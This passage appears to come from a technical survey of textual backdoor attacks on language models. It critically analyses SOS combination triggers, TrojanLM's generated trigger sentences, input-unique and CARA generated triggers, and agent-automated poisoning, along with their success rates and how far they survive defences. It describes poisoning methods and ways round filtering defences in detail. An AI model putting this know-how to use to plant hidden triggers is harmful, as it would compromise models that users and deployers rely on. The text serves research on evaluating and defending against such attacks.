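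If the model scores a text by a weighted sum of its trigger words, the n subsets that each leave out one word are enough as negative samples. If the full set scores above the threshold t and the set without word i scores at or below t, then word i must have a positive weight. Since this holds for every word, removing more words can only lower the score further. So a linear model that classifies the full set and these n subsets correctly also classifies all the smaller subsets correctly. One-word negative samples would not be enough. With a three-word trigger in which each word adds 1 to the score, the widest-margin threshold would be 2, and two-word texts would fall exactly on it.

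A neural network can break this rule. For example, it could fire on "friends" unless exactly one of the other two trigger words is also present. This condition gives the correct answer for the full trigger and for all three pairs, so it fits every inserted combination in the SOS training set, but it would also fire on "friends" alone.

BERT did not learn anything that strange. For the three-word triggers, Yang and colleagues tested fragments containing one or two of the trigger words. Grouping their published rates by the number of trigger words gives the following averages.

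| Dataset | One trigger word (no negative samples) | Two trigger words (negative samples) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Amazon | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| Twitter | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| Jigsaw | 7.9% | 11.9% |

The negative samples included pairs of trigger words but no single words. Even so, single words triggered the backdoor less often than pairs did on every dataset, as the linear model predicts. The single words and pairs also differ in wording, so the exact sizes of the gaps don't mean much.

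With four trigger words, the false triggered rates were about the same, between 4.05% and 10.85%. On Yelp, where the rate averaged 4.05%, all five test fragments contained exactly two of the four words, a case not included in the negative samples. No fragment on any dataset contained only one of the four, so the subsets furthest from the training examples were not tested. For triggers of five or more words, the argument from omit-one samples relies on the linear model and on the assumption that networks will keep behaving like it.

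Later work on larger models has mostly not measured how they respond to part of a combination. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, every configuration reached a success rate above 94%, and longer combinations did better. But it measured false activations on general queries, which don't show how the models respond to, say, two words out of three. The Composite Backdoor Attack, which spreads its keys over separate parts of the prompt, reached 100% success on Llama-7B with 3% poisoned data, according to *Lethe* (2025). *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained models on two-word phrases such as "James Bond" and "Paris France". Phrases trained together in one model worked within two percentage points of how well each worked alone, so a model can hold several two-word triggers at once. The models also misclassified about 20% of texts with "Tom Jerry",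 a pair that was not a trigger, and an error rate that high would hide a small response to part of a trigger.

### Losing the combination in fine-tuning

Negative training makes the condition more exact but may make it more fragile. Yang and colleagues tested this by planting backdoors in models with one dataset and then fine-tuning them on a different, clean dataset, as a victim might.

| Poisoned data → clean fine-tuning data | Attack success, fixed sentence | Attack success, SOS |
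|---|---|---|
| Amazon → IMDB | 96.06% | 94.23% |
| Yelp → IMDB | 96.01% | 40.21% |
| Jigsaw → Twitter | 99.97% | 99.94% |

SOS survived fine-tuning in two of the three cases, but its success rate fell by more than half in the third. Its false triggered rate stayed low, at 8 to 9%, so fine-tuning did not turn partial triggers into working ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a large model memorises a fixed sentence more easily than a pattern of independent words. They also point out that the Amazon data contain many more film reviews than the Yelp data, so fine-tuning on IMDB changes less of what the backdoor depends on. They did not test either explanation separately.

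The linear model suggests another possible reason. After negative training, the full trigger clears the threshold by only half a word's weight, so a modest drop in the words' influence can stop it from working. A fixed-sentence backdoor that also fires on fragments clears the threshold by a wider margin. Firing on fragments may therefore help a backdoor survive, even though it also lets innocent users trigger it by accident.

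### What attention maps can show

Yang and colleagues looked for the learned combination in BERT's attention weights, as they had for the fixed sentence. They plotted the last layer's weights for the position whose representation the classifier uses, averaged over all the attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights). When a review contained all three trigger words, the attention concentrated on one of them, "friends". When any of the three was missing, the weights looked like those of a clean model. Yang and colleagues compare "cinema" and "weekend" to catalysts because their presence changes how the model treats "friends".

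This contrasts with the fixed-sentence backdoor, where even a fragment of the sentence received a large share of the attention. It also fits the earlier calculation that SOS needs some interaction between the words, because a word with a fixed weight would count the same whatever else the review contained.

The map cannot show where in the model this interaction happens. By the last of BERT's twelve layers, the earlier layers have passed information between the words many times, so the representation at "friends" may contain information about all three. Perhaps an early layer detects the combination and stores the result at "friends", and the last layer only collects it. Yang and colleagues also did not alter the weights to see whether the label would change.

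Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) later made that kind of intervention on a larger model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and a harmless backdoor that its developers planted during pre-training. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch its output from English to French. The researchers recorded the model's internal values on a triggered prompt, then ran the prompt again with noise in place of the trigger. In this second run, they restored the recorded value of one component at a time and measured how much of the preference for French came back.

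No single attention head restored more than about 3% of it, and the ten strongest together restored 20 to 25%. These heads were in early layers, where they gathered information about the trigger at the last position of the prompt. From layer 28 of 32 onwards, noise at the other trigger positions made almost no difference. A last-layer map of attention to the trigger words, like the one for BERT, might therefore not show how this model recognises them.

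Word order mattered little. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, though only 69.8% when fully reversed. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly destroyed the effect. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then adds the words together, mostly regardless of their order. That resembles the weighted sum, but testing word order doesn't show how the model would respond to only two of the three words. They also warn that other types of backdoor may work differently.

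*LLM Forensics* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about inferring causes from internal signals. It studied triggers that also switch the output language, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Yet turning off those in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model rarely stopped the language switch, and activating them rarely caused it. Turning off features in the residual stream, the running representation that each layer reads and adds to, could suppress the switch.

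## How is a trigger sentence written to fit its surroundings?

To train a backdoor on "Alice" and "Bob", an attacker needs many texts that contain both names. In TrojanLM, Zhang and colleagues generate a new sentence for each text. The sentence must contain the trigger words, read fluently and suit the passage around it. Inserting the names at random would break up the surrounding sentences, and adding the same sentence to every text would give the model a phrase to memorise.

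Fluency helps hide the trigger. It also matters in text completion, where the user often writes the prompt and the attacker has no control over it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor meant to respond to such prompts should be trained on natural sentences, because those are what users write.

### Why it is hard to guarantee a later word

A language model such as GPT-2 writes from left to right. It gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these:

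p(w₁…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁).

To write a sentence, the model draws one word at a time. Now suppose that word i must be "Bob". The probability of the sentence under that condition splits into two factors:

p(w₁…wₙ | wᵢ = Bob) = p(w₁…wᵢ₋₁ | wᵢ = Bob) × p(wᵢ₊₁…wₙ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁, Bob).

The factor on the right is easy, since the model only has to continue a text that ends in "Bob". The other factor is the probability of an opening given a word that comes after it, and GPT-2 provides no such number. Bayes' rule rewrites it as

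p(opening) × p(Bob | opening) ÷ p(wᵢ = Bob).

GPT-2 can compute the first two terms for any given opening, but p(wᵢ = Bob) is a sum over every possible opening. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 3 × 10²³ openings of just five tokens, which is too many to sum over.

There is probably no general shortcut for the exact calculation. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove this even for the simple requirement that a text end at a set length. They construct a model that writes m random true-or-false values, then ends the text immediately if those values satisfy a given logical formula and continues otherwise. The probability of ending there is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who could compute it exactly could count the solutions of any such formula, a problem with no known efficient method. *Tractable Control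 for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) similarly notes that exact probabilities are often infeasible to compute when a sentence must end with a given keyword.

Both results concern exact probabilities, but an attacker only needs an acceptable sentence. The simplest approach is to generate sentences until one contains both trigger words. If the words were unrelated and each appeared in one in 1,000 generated sentences, about one sentence in a million would contain both, so each poisoned sample would take about a million attempts. Zhang and colleagues also considered editing existing sentences, but it is hard to find one that suits both the trigger words and the passage. They rejected text infilling, in which a model fills blanks in a sentence, because it was hard to make existing methods include particular words.

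### Putting the keywords first

The context-aware generative model is a version of GPT-2 that receives the required keywords before it starts the sentence. Each training example is a single string that begins with a context sentence between two markers, followed by the keywords, each with its own numbered marker. The sentence to be generated follows a separator, with a numbered placeholder in place of each keyword.

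If c is the context, k the list of keywords and s the new sentence, the model now computes

p(s | c, k) = p(s₁ | c, k) × p(s₂ | c, k, s₁) × p(s₃ | c, k, s₁, s₂) × …

Every factor depends only on text to its left, so GPT-2 can handle it. Pachet and Roy describe this kind of method as a change of model. The retrained GPT-2 learns new probabilities from examples of sentences that use their keywords, rather than reproducing those the original would assign to sentences containing "Bob".

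The paper's example shows the steps:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Context | The new TV series is so popular on Netflix. |
| Keywords | 1: Bob, 2: Alice |
| Model's output | (placeholder 2)'s boyfriend (placeholder 1) is a great fit for this series. |
| After substitution | Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series. |

The keywords can appear in the sentence in a different order from the list. Here "Alice" comes before "Bob" in the sentence, though "Bob" is listed first. A simple program then replaces each placeholder with its keyword. Only the words "this series" link the sentence to its context, and any other names could replace these two. Zhang and colleagues print the same sentence both as a training example and as a sample of the model's output, so it illustrates the format better than it demonstrates the model's ability.

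Zhang and colleagues built the training data without hand labelling. They split articles from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2, into sentences and picked 2 million pairs of neighbouring sentences at random. They made one sentence of each pair the context and the other the target, and chose two to five words from the target as keywords. Because the context could be either the earlier or the later sentence, the model learned to write sentences that come before or after a given one.

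To write a sentence, the attacker gives the model everything up to the separator and generates the rest with nucleus sampling. This method excludes very unlikely tokens by drawing each token from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. The model may leave out a placeholder, in which case the attacker starts again.

The generator uses only one neighbouring sentence as context, because Zhang and colleagues thought requiring a fit on both sides would be too restrictive. But they insert the generated sentence at a random point in the text, often between two sentences, so it may fit one and clash with the other.

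The training pairs also differ from the attack in a way that affects the quality of the generated sentence. In training, the keywords come from a sentence that appeared beside the context, so they usually belong to its subject. An attacker chooses the trigger words in advance and has to fit them into any given text. Zhang and colleagues hand-picked word pairs such as "clear" with "potato" and "cut" with "wool", which would rarely appear beside a sentence about football or Netflix.

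General-purpose models can now write triggers that fit their surroundings, without a purpose-built generator. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), an agent built on a large language model proposes a trigger that is relevant to the topic and blends into the instruction.

### Why did people rate real sentences lower?

Zhang and colleagues took 20 pairs of neighbouring sentences from WebText and kept one sentence of each pair as the context. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated four versions of the other sentence from 1 to 5: the real sentence, the real sentence with two to four random word changes, a continuation by ordinary GPT-2, and a sentence from the context-aware model. Seventy workers took part, and at least 20 rated each sentence. The ± figures are presumably standard deviations.

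| Version rated | Fluency | Fit with context |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware model | 3.84 ± 1.18 | 3.54 ± 1.36 |
| Real sentence | 3.77 ± 1.18 | 2.98 ± 1.46 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 3.67 ± 1.30 | 3.29 ± 1.44 |
| Real sentence with random changes | 2.81 ± 1.29 | not rated |

The fluency gap of 0.07 between the context-aware model and real text is too small to distinguish from chance. Its standard error would be about 0.08 if the 400 ratings of each kind were independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the ratings cover only 20 sentences. The gap in context fit is 0.56 in the paper's table (its text gives 0.44), which is more than five times the corresponding standard error. Chance variation in individual ratings is therefore unlikely to explain this gap, although an unrepresentative selection of 20 pairs could have contributed.

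The real sentences probably scored lower on context fit because the next sentence of an article may introduce a new person or point, and a worker who sees only two sentences can't tell how they connect. A language model tends to stay on the subject it has just been given, which looks like a good fit when there is nothing else to judge by. This explanation is more likely than a 2020 model writing better continuations than the articles' own authors. Ordinary GPT-2 also beat the real sentences on context fit, without any keywords, which supports this explanation.

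The raters may also have missed problems of meaning. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had workers rate short stories written by people and by a fine-tuned GPT-2. When different workers rated the two kinds separately, the scores were similar. On one day, the human stories scored 3.46 for relevance to their prompt and GPT-2's scored 3.44. When workers saw a story of each kind together, the scores were 3.49 and 2.70. English teachers gave scores of 3.82 and 2.54 even without the direct comparison. All the groups rated the two kinds similarly for grammar.

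Many of the workers also rushed. When Karpinska and colleagues removed workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, they lost about 42% of the ratings. The average relevance rating for the same human-written stories varied by 0.25 between days, more than three times the fluency gap in the TrojanLM study.

Zhang and colleagues' workers noticed the random word changes, so they were paying some attention. The results therefore suggest that the generated sentences have few obvious wording errors. The results are weaker evidence that a careful reader would accept what the sentences say, and such a reader might still be able to tell them from real ones.

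The study also gave the generator an easier task than the attack does. Its keywords were two to four words taken from the real neighbouring sentence, so they already suited the context. The score of 3.54 is therefore for sentences built around suitable words. Nobody rated how well sentences built around "clear" and "potato" fit their context.

### What happens with unsuitable words

In one example from the paper, the passage is about the jerseys the Denver Broncos wore in the Super Bowl and quotes their former quarterback, John Elway. The generator added a second quotation attributed to him: "We're not going to get clear until we see the potato in the uniform".

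The sentence takes its speaker, quotation marks and subject of uniforms from the sentence before it, and its grammar is mostly sound, but it makes no sense. Someone skimming the passage might not notice it, but someone looking for the answer to a question probably would. Given "frozen" and "forest" for a text about eye damage from solar eclipses, the generator similarly described an eclipse as "a massive of frozen light" falling over the forest. Easier words gave better results, such as "This is a good window to turn things around" for "window" and "turn".

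Forcing particular words into a sentence probably lowers its quality. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) avoids this constraint by having a generative model rewrite the whole text, and the rewriting itself is the trigger. Its poisoned texts had an average perplexity of 41.73, more than 100 points lower than those of two other rewriting attacks. The paper attributes this to the lack of explicit conditions on the generator. It did not compare its texts with TrojanLM's sentences, so the effect of the keywords on quality remains unmeasured.

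A later paper, *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), argues that existing triggers often make text unnatural or inconsistent and that people can easily spot them. The paper proposes a competing attack, and its example of a sentence trigger is the fixed remark about a 3D film, which was not written to fit any particular text, but the criticism still applies to the potato sentence.

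### Does the sentence change the right answer?

An attack success rate is valid only if inserting the trigger leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a trigger sentence were abusive, for example, a model would be right to label the comment toxic. To check this, Zhang and colleagues showed 80 Mechanical Turk workers comments and question-answering passages with the trigger sentence underlined, and asked whether the original answer was correct with and without it.

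The inserted sentence changed people's answers in 16% of cases (± 0.37) in the toxicity test, which used 40 triggered comments, and in 21% of cases (± 0.28) in the question-answering test, which used 20 triggered passages. The ± 0.37 adds no information, because any set of yes-or-no answers that averages 0.16 has a standard deviation of 0.37.

Zhang and colleagues describe both rates as below 20%, although one is 21%, and conclude that the sentences have a limited effect on readers. Careless answers may account for part of either rate. As a quality check, the study included texts with harmless passages underlined. The rate of changed answers on those texts would show how much carelessness contributed, but the paper doesn't report it.

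The correct answer may have changed for up to a fifth of the inputs. Even if it did change for all of them, this couldn't explain most of the attack's success, because the models changed their output on more than 80% of triggered inputs in most tests. But with that much uncertainty, a difference of a few points between two attack success rates means little.

### Trigger sentences and scattered words

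For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors on the same trigger words inserted at random positions, without a sentence around them. Each table cell gives the success rate with a trigger sentence, then the rate with scattered words. An attack succeeds if the model gives the attacker's label in the toxicity tests, an answer from inside the trigger sentence in question answering, or a toxic continuation in text completion.

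| Task and model | One noun | Noun and verb | Noun and adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment → "toxic", BERT, partial tuning | 99.3% / 49.0% | 94.8% / 93.0% | 94.5% / 82.3% |
| Toxic comment → "harmless", BERT, partial tuning | 98.5% / 71.0% | 96.8% / 96.8% | 97.3% / 97.8% |
| Question answering, BERT, full tuning | 83.0% / 72.2% | 92.5% / 70.2% | 87.9% / 69.4% |
| Text completion, GPT-2, partial tuning | 97.0% / 86.0% | 94.9% / 89.6% | 94.0% / 89.8% |
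| Text completion, GPT-2, full tuning | 73.7% / 47.3% | 78.8% / 60.1% | 79.8% / 69.9% |

The best-known comparison is in the top left cell, where a sentence doubled the success rate of a single noun. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scattered words work much less well in comment classification. That is true of single nouns, but in three of the four tests with word pairs the two methods were within two percentage points, and in one of these scattered words did slightly better. Each single-noun figure is also an average over only four nouns ("Alice", "shuttle", "cage" and "noodles"), so one that worked badly could lower it a lot.

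In question answering, placing word pairs in a trigger sentence also raised the attack success rate, by 18 to 22 percentage points over scattering the words. This comparison is harder to interpret because a successful attack has to draw the answer from the trigger sentence. The paper doesn't explain what counted as success when the words were scattered and there was no such sentence.

The trigger sentence helped most consistently in text completion, where it had an advantage in all six comparisons. It also made the backdoor more selective. After full tuning, a model trained on scattered single nouns gave toxic responses to 4.4% of clean prompts, compared with 0.4% for a model trained on trigger sentences. For noun-adjective pairs, the rates were 4.6% and 0.5%. Responses were labeled toxic or not by an automatic classifier. When people checked a sample, they judged 93% of the responses labeled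 toxic to be toxic, and 2% of the others.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues say that the scattered-word attack differs from TrojanLM only in how it inserts the words, which implies that it also uses negative samples. Elsewhere they say that it ignores the logical relationship between the words, which suggests that it may not use them. If it used none, its models had an easier task with word pairs, and the table understates what the sentence contributes for those pairs.

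Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less about the victim. A backdoor trained on tweets worked on 90 to 97% of triggered Wikipedia comments. One trained on questions about CNN news articles worked on 96 to 98% of triggered Wikipedia passages, but the model answered only 58 to 59% of ordinary questions exactly right, compared with 80% for an untampered BERT, so a user who tested it would probably notice. When a single model carried the backdoor for both comment classification and question answering, the attack worked on at least 93% of triggered passages, but on fewer than half of the harmless comments it was supposed to make the model label as toxic.

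### Why a sentence might strengthen the signal

Zhang and colleagues suggest that putting the trigger words in a sentence amplifies the trigger pattern. They don't explain how and ran no experiment to find out, but two mechanisms seem plausible.

One reason to give a trigger word its own sentence is that its representation should then vary less between poisoned samples, which gives the model a steadier pattern to learn. BERT and GPT-2 represent each word partly through its neighbours. A noun inserted into the middle of an existing phrase has different neighbours every time and often no grammatical role, whereas in a sentence of its own, a word such as "Alice" is usually the subject or object of a verb.

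The rest of the trigger sentence may also affect what the model learns. It adds perhaps a dozen words besides the trigger word, and this added text appears only in poisoned samples. It may have a style typical of the generator or slightly change the subject. A model could learn to respond to these features as well as to "Alice", which would raise the success rate without making the backdoor respond more specifically to its trigger.

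Only combination triggers have negative samples, which also contain generated sentences and so should weaken this second effect. The style of the sentence could therefore help single nouns much more than pairs. The results fit this pattern in both comment tests and, less strongly, in text completion. In question answering the pattern reverses, perhaps because the sentence there also has to supply the answer. A direct test would insert generated sentences without the trigger noun and count how often the backdoor fired, but the paper reports no such test for single nouns.

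In 2022, Cui, Yuan and colleagues compared many attacks under common conditions in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. When they poisoned the same share of the data in the same way, a fixed sentence usually succeeded more often than a rare word, a sentence structure or a writing style. This shows that models learn sentence triggers easily, but it supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation only indirectly, because a fixed sentence repeats the same words every time, whereas a generated one doesn't.

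Cui and colleagues also reran TrojanLM on BERT, with film-review snippets that average 19 words. The attack succeeded on 97.26% of triggered texts, and the inserted sentences raised perplexity by only 5, compared with 351 for a rare-word attack. But the triggered texts scored only 7.10 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where identical texts should score 100. The rare-word attack scored 93.21, and SOS, the three-word attack by Yang and colleagues, scored 71.90. In a review this short, a generated sentence can easily make up half of the text.

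Some of the 97.26% may therefore come from texts that no longer read as the same review. Cui and colleagues raise this concern about another result. They planted the backdoors using the snippets, then fine-tuned the models on clean IMDB reviews. TrojanLM still succeeded 92.72% of the time, the highest rate of six attacks, while SOS fell to 10.54%. They warn that attacks that survive fine-tuning this well often distort the original text. That explanation seems less convincing for IMDB, where reviews average 232 words and one extra sentence changes little. When they instead planted the backdoors using IMDB and fine-tuned on the snippets, TrojanLM had the lowest success rate of the six, at 70.07%. If its trigger sentence worked by outweighing the rest of the review, it should have done best on the shortest texts.

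## What is the trigger when every input gets a different generated sentence?

TrojanLM writes a new sentence for every text, but each sentence contains "Alice" and "Bob", so the trigger is still a pair of words. Other attacks use no fixed words. A language model continues each text, and the attacker uses the generated sentence as the trigger. The poisoned samples need not share any particular word, but a model trained on them can still learn to give the target output.

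When the generated sentence differs in every poisoned sample, the model must be responding to something else that the samples share. This could be a pattern in the generator's output, such as frequent phrases or predictable word choices, or the relation between the generated sentence and the text before it. It could also be something as crude as the presence of an extra sentence. Which cue the model uses affects who can activate the backdoor and what would break it.

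### Continuing the text

In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) assume a contributor who controls less than 3% of the training data. In their main test, BERT learned to label toxic comments as harmless when a generated sentence followed them. They generated these sentences with either a small LSTM trained on 9,571 comments or PPLM, a method that steers GPT-2 towards a chosen topic.

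With the LSTM, 292 poisoned samples (1% of the training set) gave an attack success rate of up to 99.40%. With PPLM, poisoning 3% of the training set gave a success rate of 97%. Performance on clean comments hardly changed. With less than 0.5% poisoned data, an English-to-French translator added a sentence directing readers to a website in more than 95% of triggered translations. In question answering, the generator wrote the question itself, and 421 poisoned examples from PPLM gave success rates of 91 to 92%.

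Topic words cannot explain the PPLM results, because Li and colleagues trained on sentences about subjects such as law, religion and space, then tested on sentences about the military and monsters.

The generators' output did have recognisable patterns. The LSTM sometimes repeated a clause such as "i am not sure what you are doing" within one sentence. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on detecting such backdoors, includes a continuation that repeats "I'm not ashamed of" three times. Li and colleagues found that both generators reused phrases more than human writers did, and that PPLM's sentences had unusually low perplexity. They suspected that features like these formed the trigger but didn't isolate one.

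Less fluent sentences made better triggers in some tests but not in others. In question answering, the LSTM beat the more fluent PPLM by about six percentage points when each supplied 0.5% of the data. Li and colleagues also made the LSTM pick the most likely word at every step, which they expected to reduce fluency. With this change, the attack worked slightly better on comments and worse in translation.

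### Would any extra sentence do?

Li and colleagues also trained a backdoor with human-written sentences as triggers. They added a sentence drawn at random from the 9,571 comments used to train the LSTM to the end of each poisoned sample. With 1% poisoned data, the attack success rate reached only 38%, compared with 99% for generated sentences. When they drew from only 100 sentences, the rate rose to 98%, presumably because the model could memorise sentences that appeared several times.

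An extra sentence was therefore not enough of a cue in this dataset, where many ordinary comments already have several sentences. A clash with the preceding text wasn't enough either, since a sentence from someone else's comment would usually be off topic. The generated sentences differed from those taken from other comments because a machine wrote them and they continued the text. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Finding out would require a test with generated sentences attached to the wrong texts.

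### Tying the sentence to one text

*Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* describes an attack, which it calls both NURA and IDBA, in which GPT-2 writes a trigger sentence for each input. Each sentence is meant to activate the backdoor only in the input it was written for. The attacker must control the training, so the threat comes from whoever supplies the model.

1. GPT-2 reads a text and writes a sentence to follow it. The attacker adds the sentence and changes the label to the target.
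2. For other examples, the attacker adds a sentence that GPT-2 wrote for a different text and keeps the correct label. These work like the negative samples for word pairs, except that the missing part is the match between sentence and text.
3. BERT trains on both kinds of example and on clean texts. Its errors also adjust GPT-2, which learns to write sentences that BERT can recognise.
4. A penalty keeps GPT-2's word probabilities close to their original values, so that the sentences stay fluent.

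The quantity that training reduces is

λ₁ × (error on clean and poisoned texts) + λ₂ × (error on mismatched pairs) + λ₃ × (GPT-2's drift from its original probabilities),

where the three weights add up to 1. Step 3 needs a workaround, because picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice and gives training no gradual slope to follow. The attack replaces the choice with a weighted blend of possible words.

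The paper tests the attack on film-review snippets (SST-2), news items in four subject classes (AG's News) and posts that may be offensive (OLID). It also reports how often the model gives the correct label when a text contains a sentence borrowed from another text. A rare-word backdoor that fires on every text scores 49.94% on SST-2, because about half the snippets already have the target label. A model unaffected by borrowed sentences would match its accuracy on clean texts, around 90%. A result's position between these two scores gives a rough estimate of how often borrowed sentences activate the backdoor.

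| Version of the attack | SST-2: own sentence | SST-2: borrowed sentence (estimate) | AG's News: own sentence | AG's News: borrowed sentence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatched pairs in training | 99.45% | 94% | 97.83% | 70% |
| Mismatched pairs, ordinary GPT-2 | 89.84% | 50% | 90.19% | 18% |
| Mismatched pairs, adjusted GPT-2 | 93.79% | about 0% | 94.32% | 1% |

Without mismatched pairs in the training data, the model's output mostly didn't depend on whether the sentence belonged to the text. The model may have relied on the presence of a second sentence rather than on patterns typical of GPT-2, because SST-2 consists of single sentences and almost any text with a second one was poisoned. Borrowed sentences worked less often on AG's News, where the texts are about twice as long.

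With mismatched pairs in training, the model learned to use the match between a sentence and its text. It learned this only partly from ordinary GPT-2 sentences and much better when GPT-2 was trained too. The full attack was less exact on OLID, where sentences generated for other texts still triggered the backdoor about 12% of the time. The paper doesn't identify what linked a sentence to its text, but one printed example suggests that copied words may have been an easy clue. In it, the generator nearly repeats the opening of a news item about a ceasefire in Afghanistan.

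Making the condition more exact also made the backdoor easier to disrupt. The paper tested a defence that translates each text into Chinese and back before it is given to the model.

| Attack success rate | SST-2 | AG's News | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatched pairs, original text | 99.45% | 97.83% | 99.06% |
| No mismatched pairs, translated | 99.23% | 94.27% | 98.21% |
| Full attack, original text | 93.79% | 94.32% | 94.16% |
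| Full attack, translated | 83.47% | 80.23% | 83.75% |

Translation changes wording, so the simpler version was probably responding to something coarser than GPT-2's exact words. An extra bland sentence, for example, would still be there after translation into another language and back. The full attack depends on a match between two pieces of text, and translation can weaken that match by changing either one.

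A filter that deletes suspicious single words did little to stop the full attack on SST-2: 93.09% of triggered texts still worked. Filtering out texts with high perplexity was even less effective, keeping 99.89% of the poisoned snippets and 95.55% of the clean ones, because GPT-2's sentences made the texts more predictable. The paper's results only partly support its claim that its attacks resist defences better than the others it tested. The version without mismatched pairs had the best average result against the word filter and translation on SST-2 and AG's News. On OLID it averaged 97.44%, slightly below the 98.22% of an older attack that rewrites texts into a fixed grammatical pattern. The full attack did worse than that older attack on all three datasets.

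### CARA and the lost original

Chan, Tay and colleagues had already proposed a trigger without fixed wording in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (2020). Their system, CARA, generates a replacement for the text instead of adding to it. An encoder turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), the attacker alters the vector, and a decoder turns the result back into a sentence.

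To plant a trigger related to the word "Asian" in restaurant reviews, Chan and colleagues averaged the vectors of reviews that contained the word. They called this average the signature, δ. They then combined it with the vector z of each review they wanted to poison:

z′ = (z + λδ) ÷ ‖z + λδ‖.

The division restores the vector's length to 1, and λ sets the strength of the signature. The decoder generated a new review from z′. Training had removed information about the label from the vectors, and a separate decoder for each label was supposed to keep a positive review positive. The attacker then labelled the new review negative.

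The main tests used λ = 2. Since z and δ both have length 1, the signature counted twice as much as the original review, and little of the original remained. "He was clever, funny and very engaging" became "This place is good Asian food". A signature built from "waitress" turned "Staff is great!" into "Our waitress was so very good!" People judged 61% of the "waitress" reviews and 29% of the "Asian" ones natural, compared with 96% of real reviews.

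Yang and colleagues object that CARA's texts differ so much from the originals that the attack is meaningless in some real applications. An attacker who wants to get a particular abusive message past a filter gains nothing if CARA turns it into a different message. The objection is weaker if the attacker wants to bias a classifier against other people's reviews of Asian restaurants, because those reviewers would write the trigger themselves. However, Chan and colleagues measured success on texts generated by CARA, so their success rates don't show how often a real review would activate the backdoor.

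It is also unclear how far CARA avoids relying on fixed words. Many of the generated "waitress" reviews contain the word "waitress" itself. The "Asian" reviews use more varied words, such as "Thai" and "Korean".

### Would a clean model make the same mistake?

Comparing a backdoored model with a clean one matters especially for generated text, which can change the correct answer or be strange enough to cause an ordinary error. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* turns the comparison into a measure, using the same triggered texts for both models:

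attack success rate difference = |success on the backdoored model − success on the clean model|.

Chan and colleagues published the numbers needed to apply this to CARA. They tested it on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The table gives BERT's results on two datasets for this task, SNLI and MNLI, with 10% of the samples poisoned.

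| Dataset and change | Backdoored model | Clean model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, entailment → contradiction | 99.6% | 54.5% | 45.1 |
| SNLI, contradiction → entailment | 99.4% | 0.03% | 99.4 |
| MNLI, entailment → contradiction | 99.5% | 20.8% | 78.7 |
| MNLI, contradiction → entailment | 99.4% | 0.5% | 98.9 |

The backdoored models have almost identical success rates, but the differences from the clean model's rates vary. Suppose the first sentence describes a man playing a guitar outdoors and the second correctly states that a man is making music. If CARA rewrites the second sentence inaccurately, the result may well contradict the first. But an inaccurate rewrite of a false statement will rarely make it follow from the first sentence. The clean model's 54.5% therefore probably includes many texts whose correct label changed.

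The difference can also make a backdoor look weaker than it is. When a clean model already gives the target label for 54.5% of the triggered texts, a backdoor can add at most 45.5 points. This one added 45.1, so the low difference mainly shows that the triggered texts were a poor test.

Other attacks in this group lack such a clear comparison. The closest one for Li and colleagues' attack is the 38% success rate with varied human sentences, which suggests that adding a sentence alone accounts for well under half of the 99%. This comparison is rough because in one passage they describe replacing the second half of a comment with the generated text, which could remove the abuse that made the comment toxic.

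In the input-unique attack, BERT's errors are used to adjust GPT-2, so the generator might learn to write sentences that would push any classifier towards the target label. Borrowed sentences hardly changed the model's answers on SST-2, which is some evidence against this, but that model had been trained to ignore them. The paper gives no success rate for a clean model. Some more recent work includes a clean model as a control from the start. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for testing backdoor detection, trains a clean counterpart for each poisoned setting.

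### When a large language model picks the trigger

The language-model agent in *AutoBackdoor* automates the whole attack. It chooses a trigger phrase, writes instructions that contain it, and pairs them with the answers the attacker wants. It then checks whether the phrase fits naturally in each instruction. If it doesn't, the agent revises the example for up to three rounds and discards it if the phrase still doesn't fit. Finally, it starts the fine-tuning.

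This attack is closer to TrojanLM than to the input-unique attack because the trigger phrase stays fixed within a task, even though the surrounding instruction is new each time. In one test, the agent's goal was to make a model recommend a particular brand, for example by answering "McDonald's" when a request mentions "fast food". The table compares this attack's success rates with those of an ordinary attack that inserts a trigger at a random position.

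| Model | Agent's trigger, 10 samples | Random insertion, 10 samples | Agent's trigger, 200 samples | Random insertion, 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.67% | 60.33% | 96.34% | 94.74% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.29% | 36.02% | 94.16% | 94.13% |
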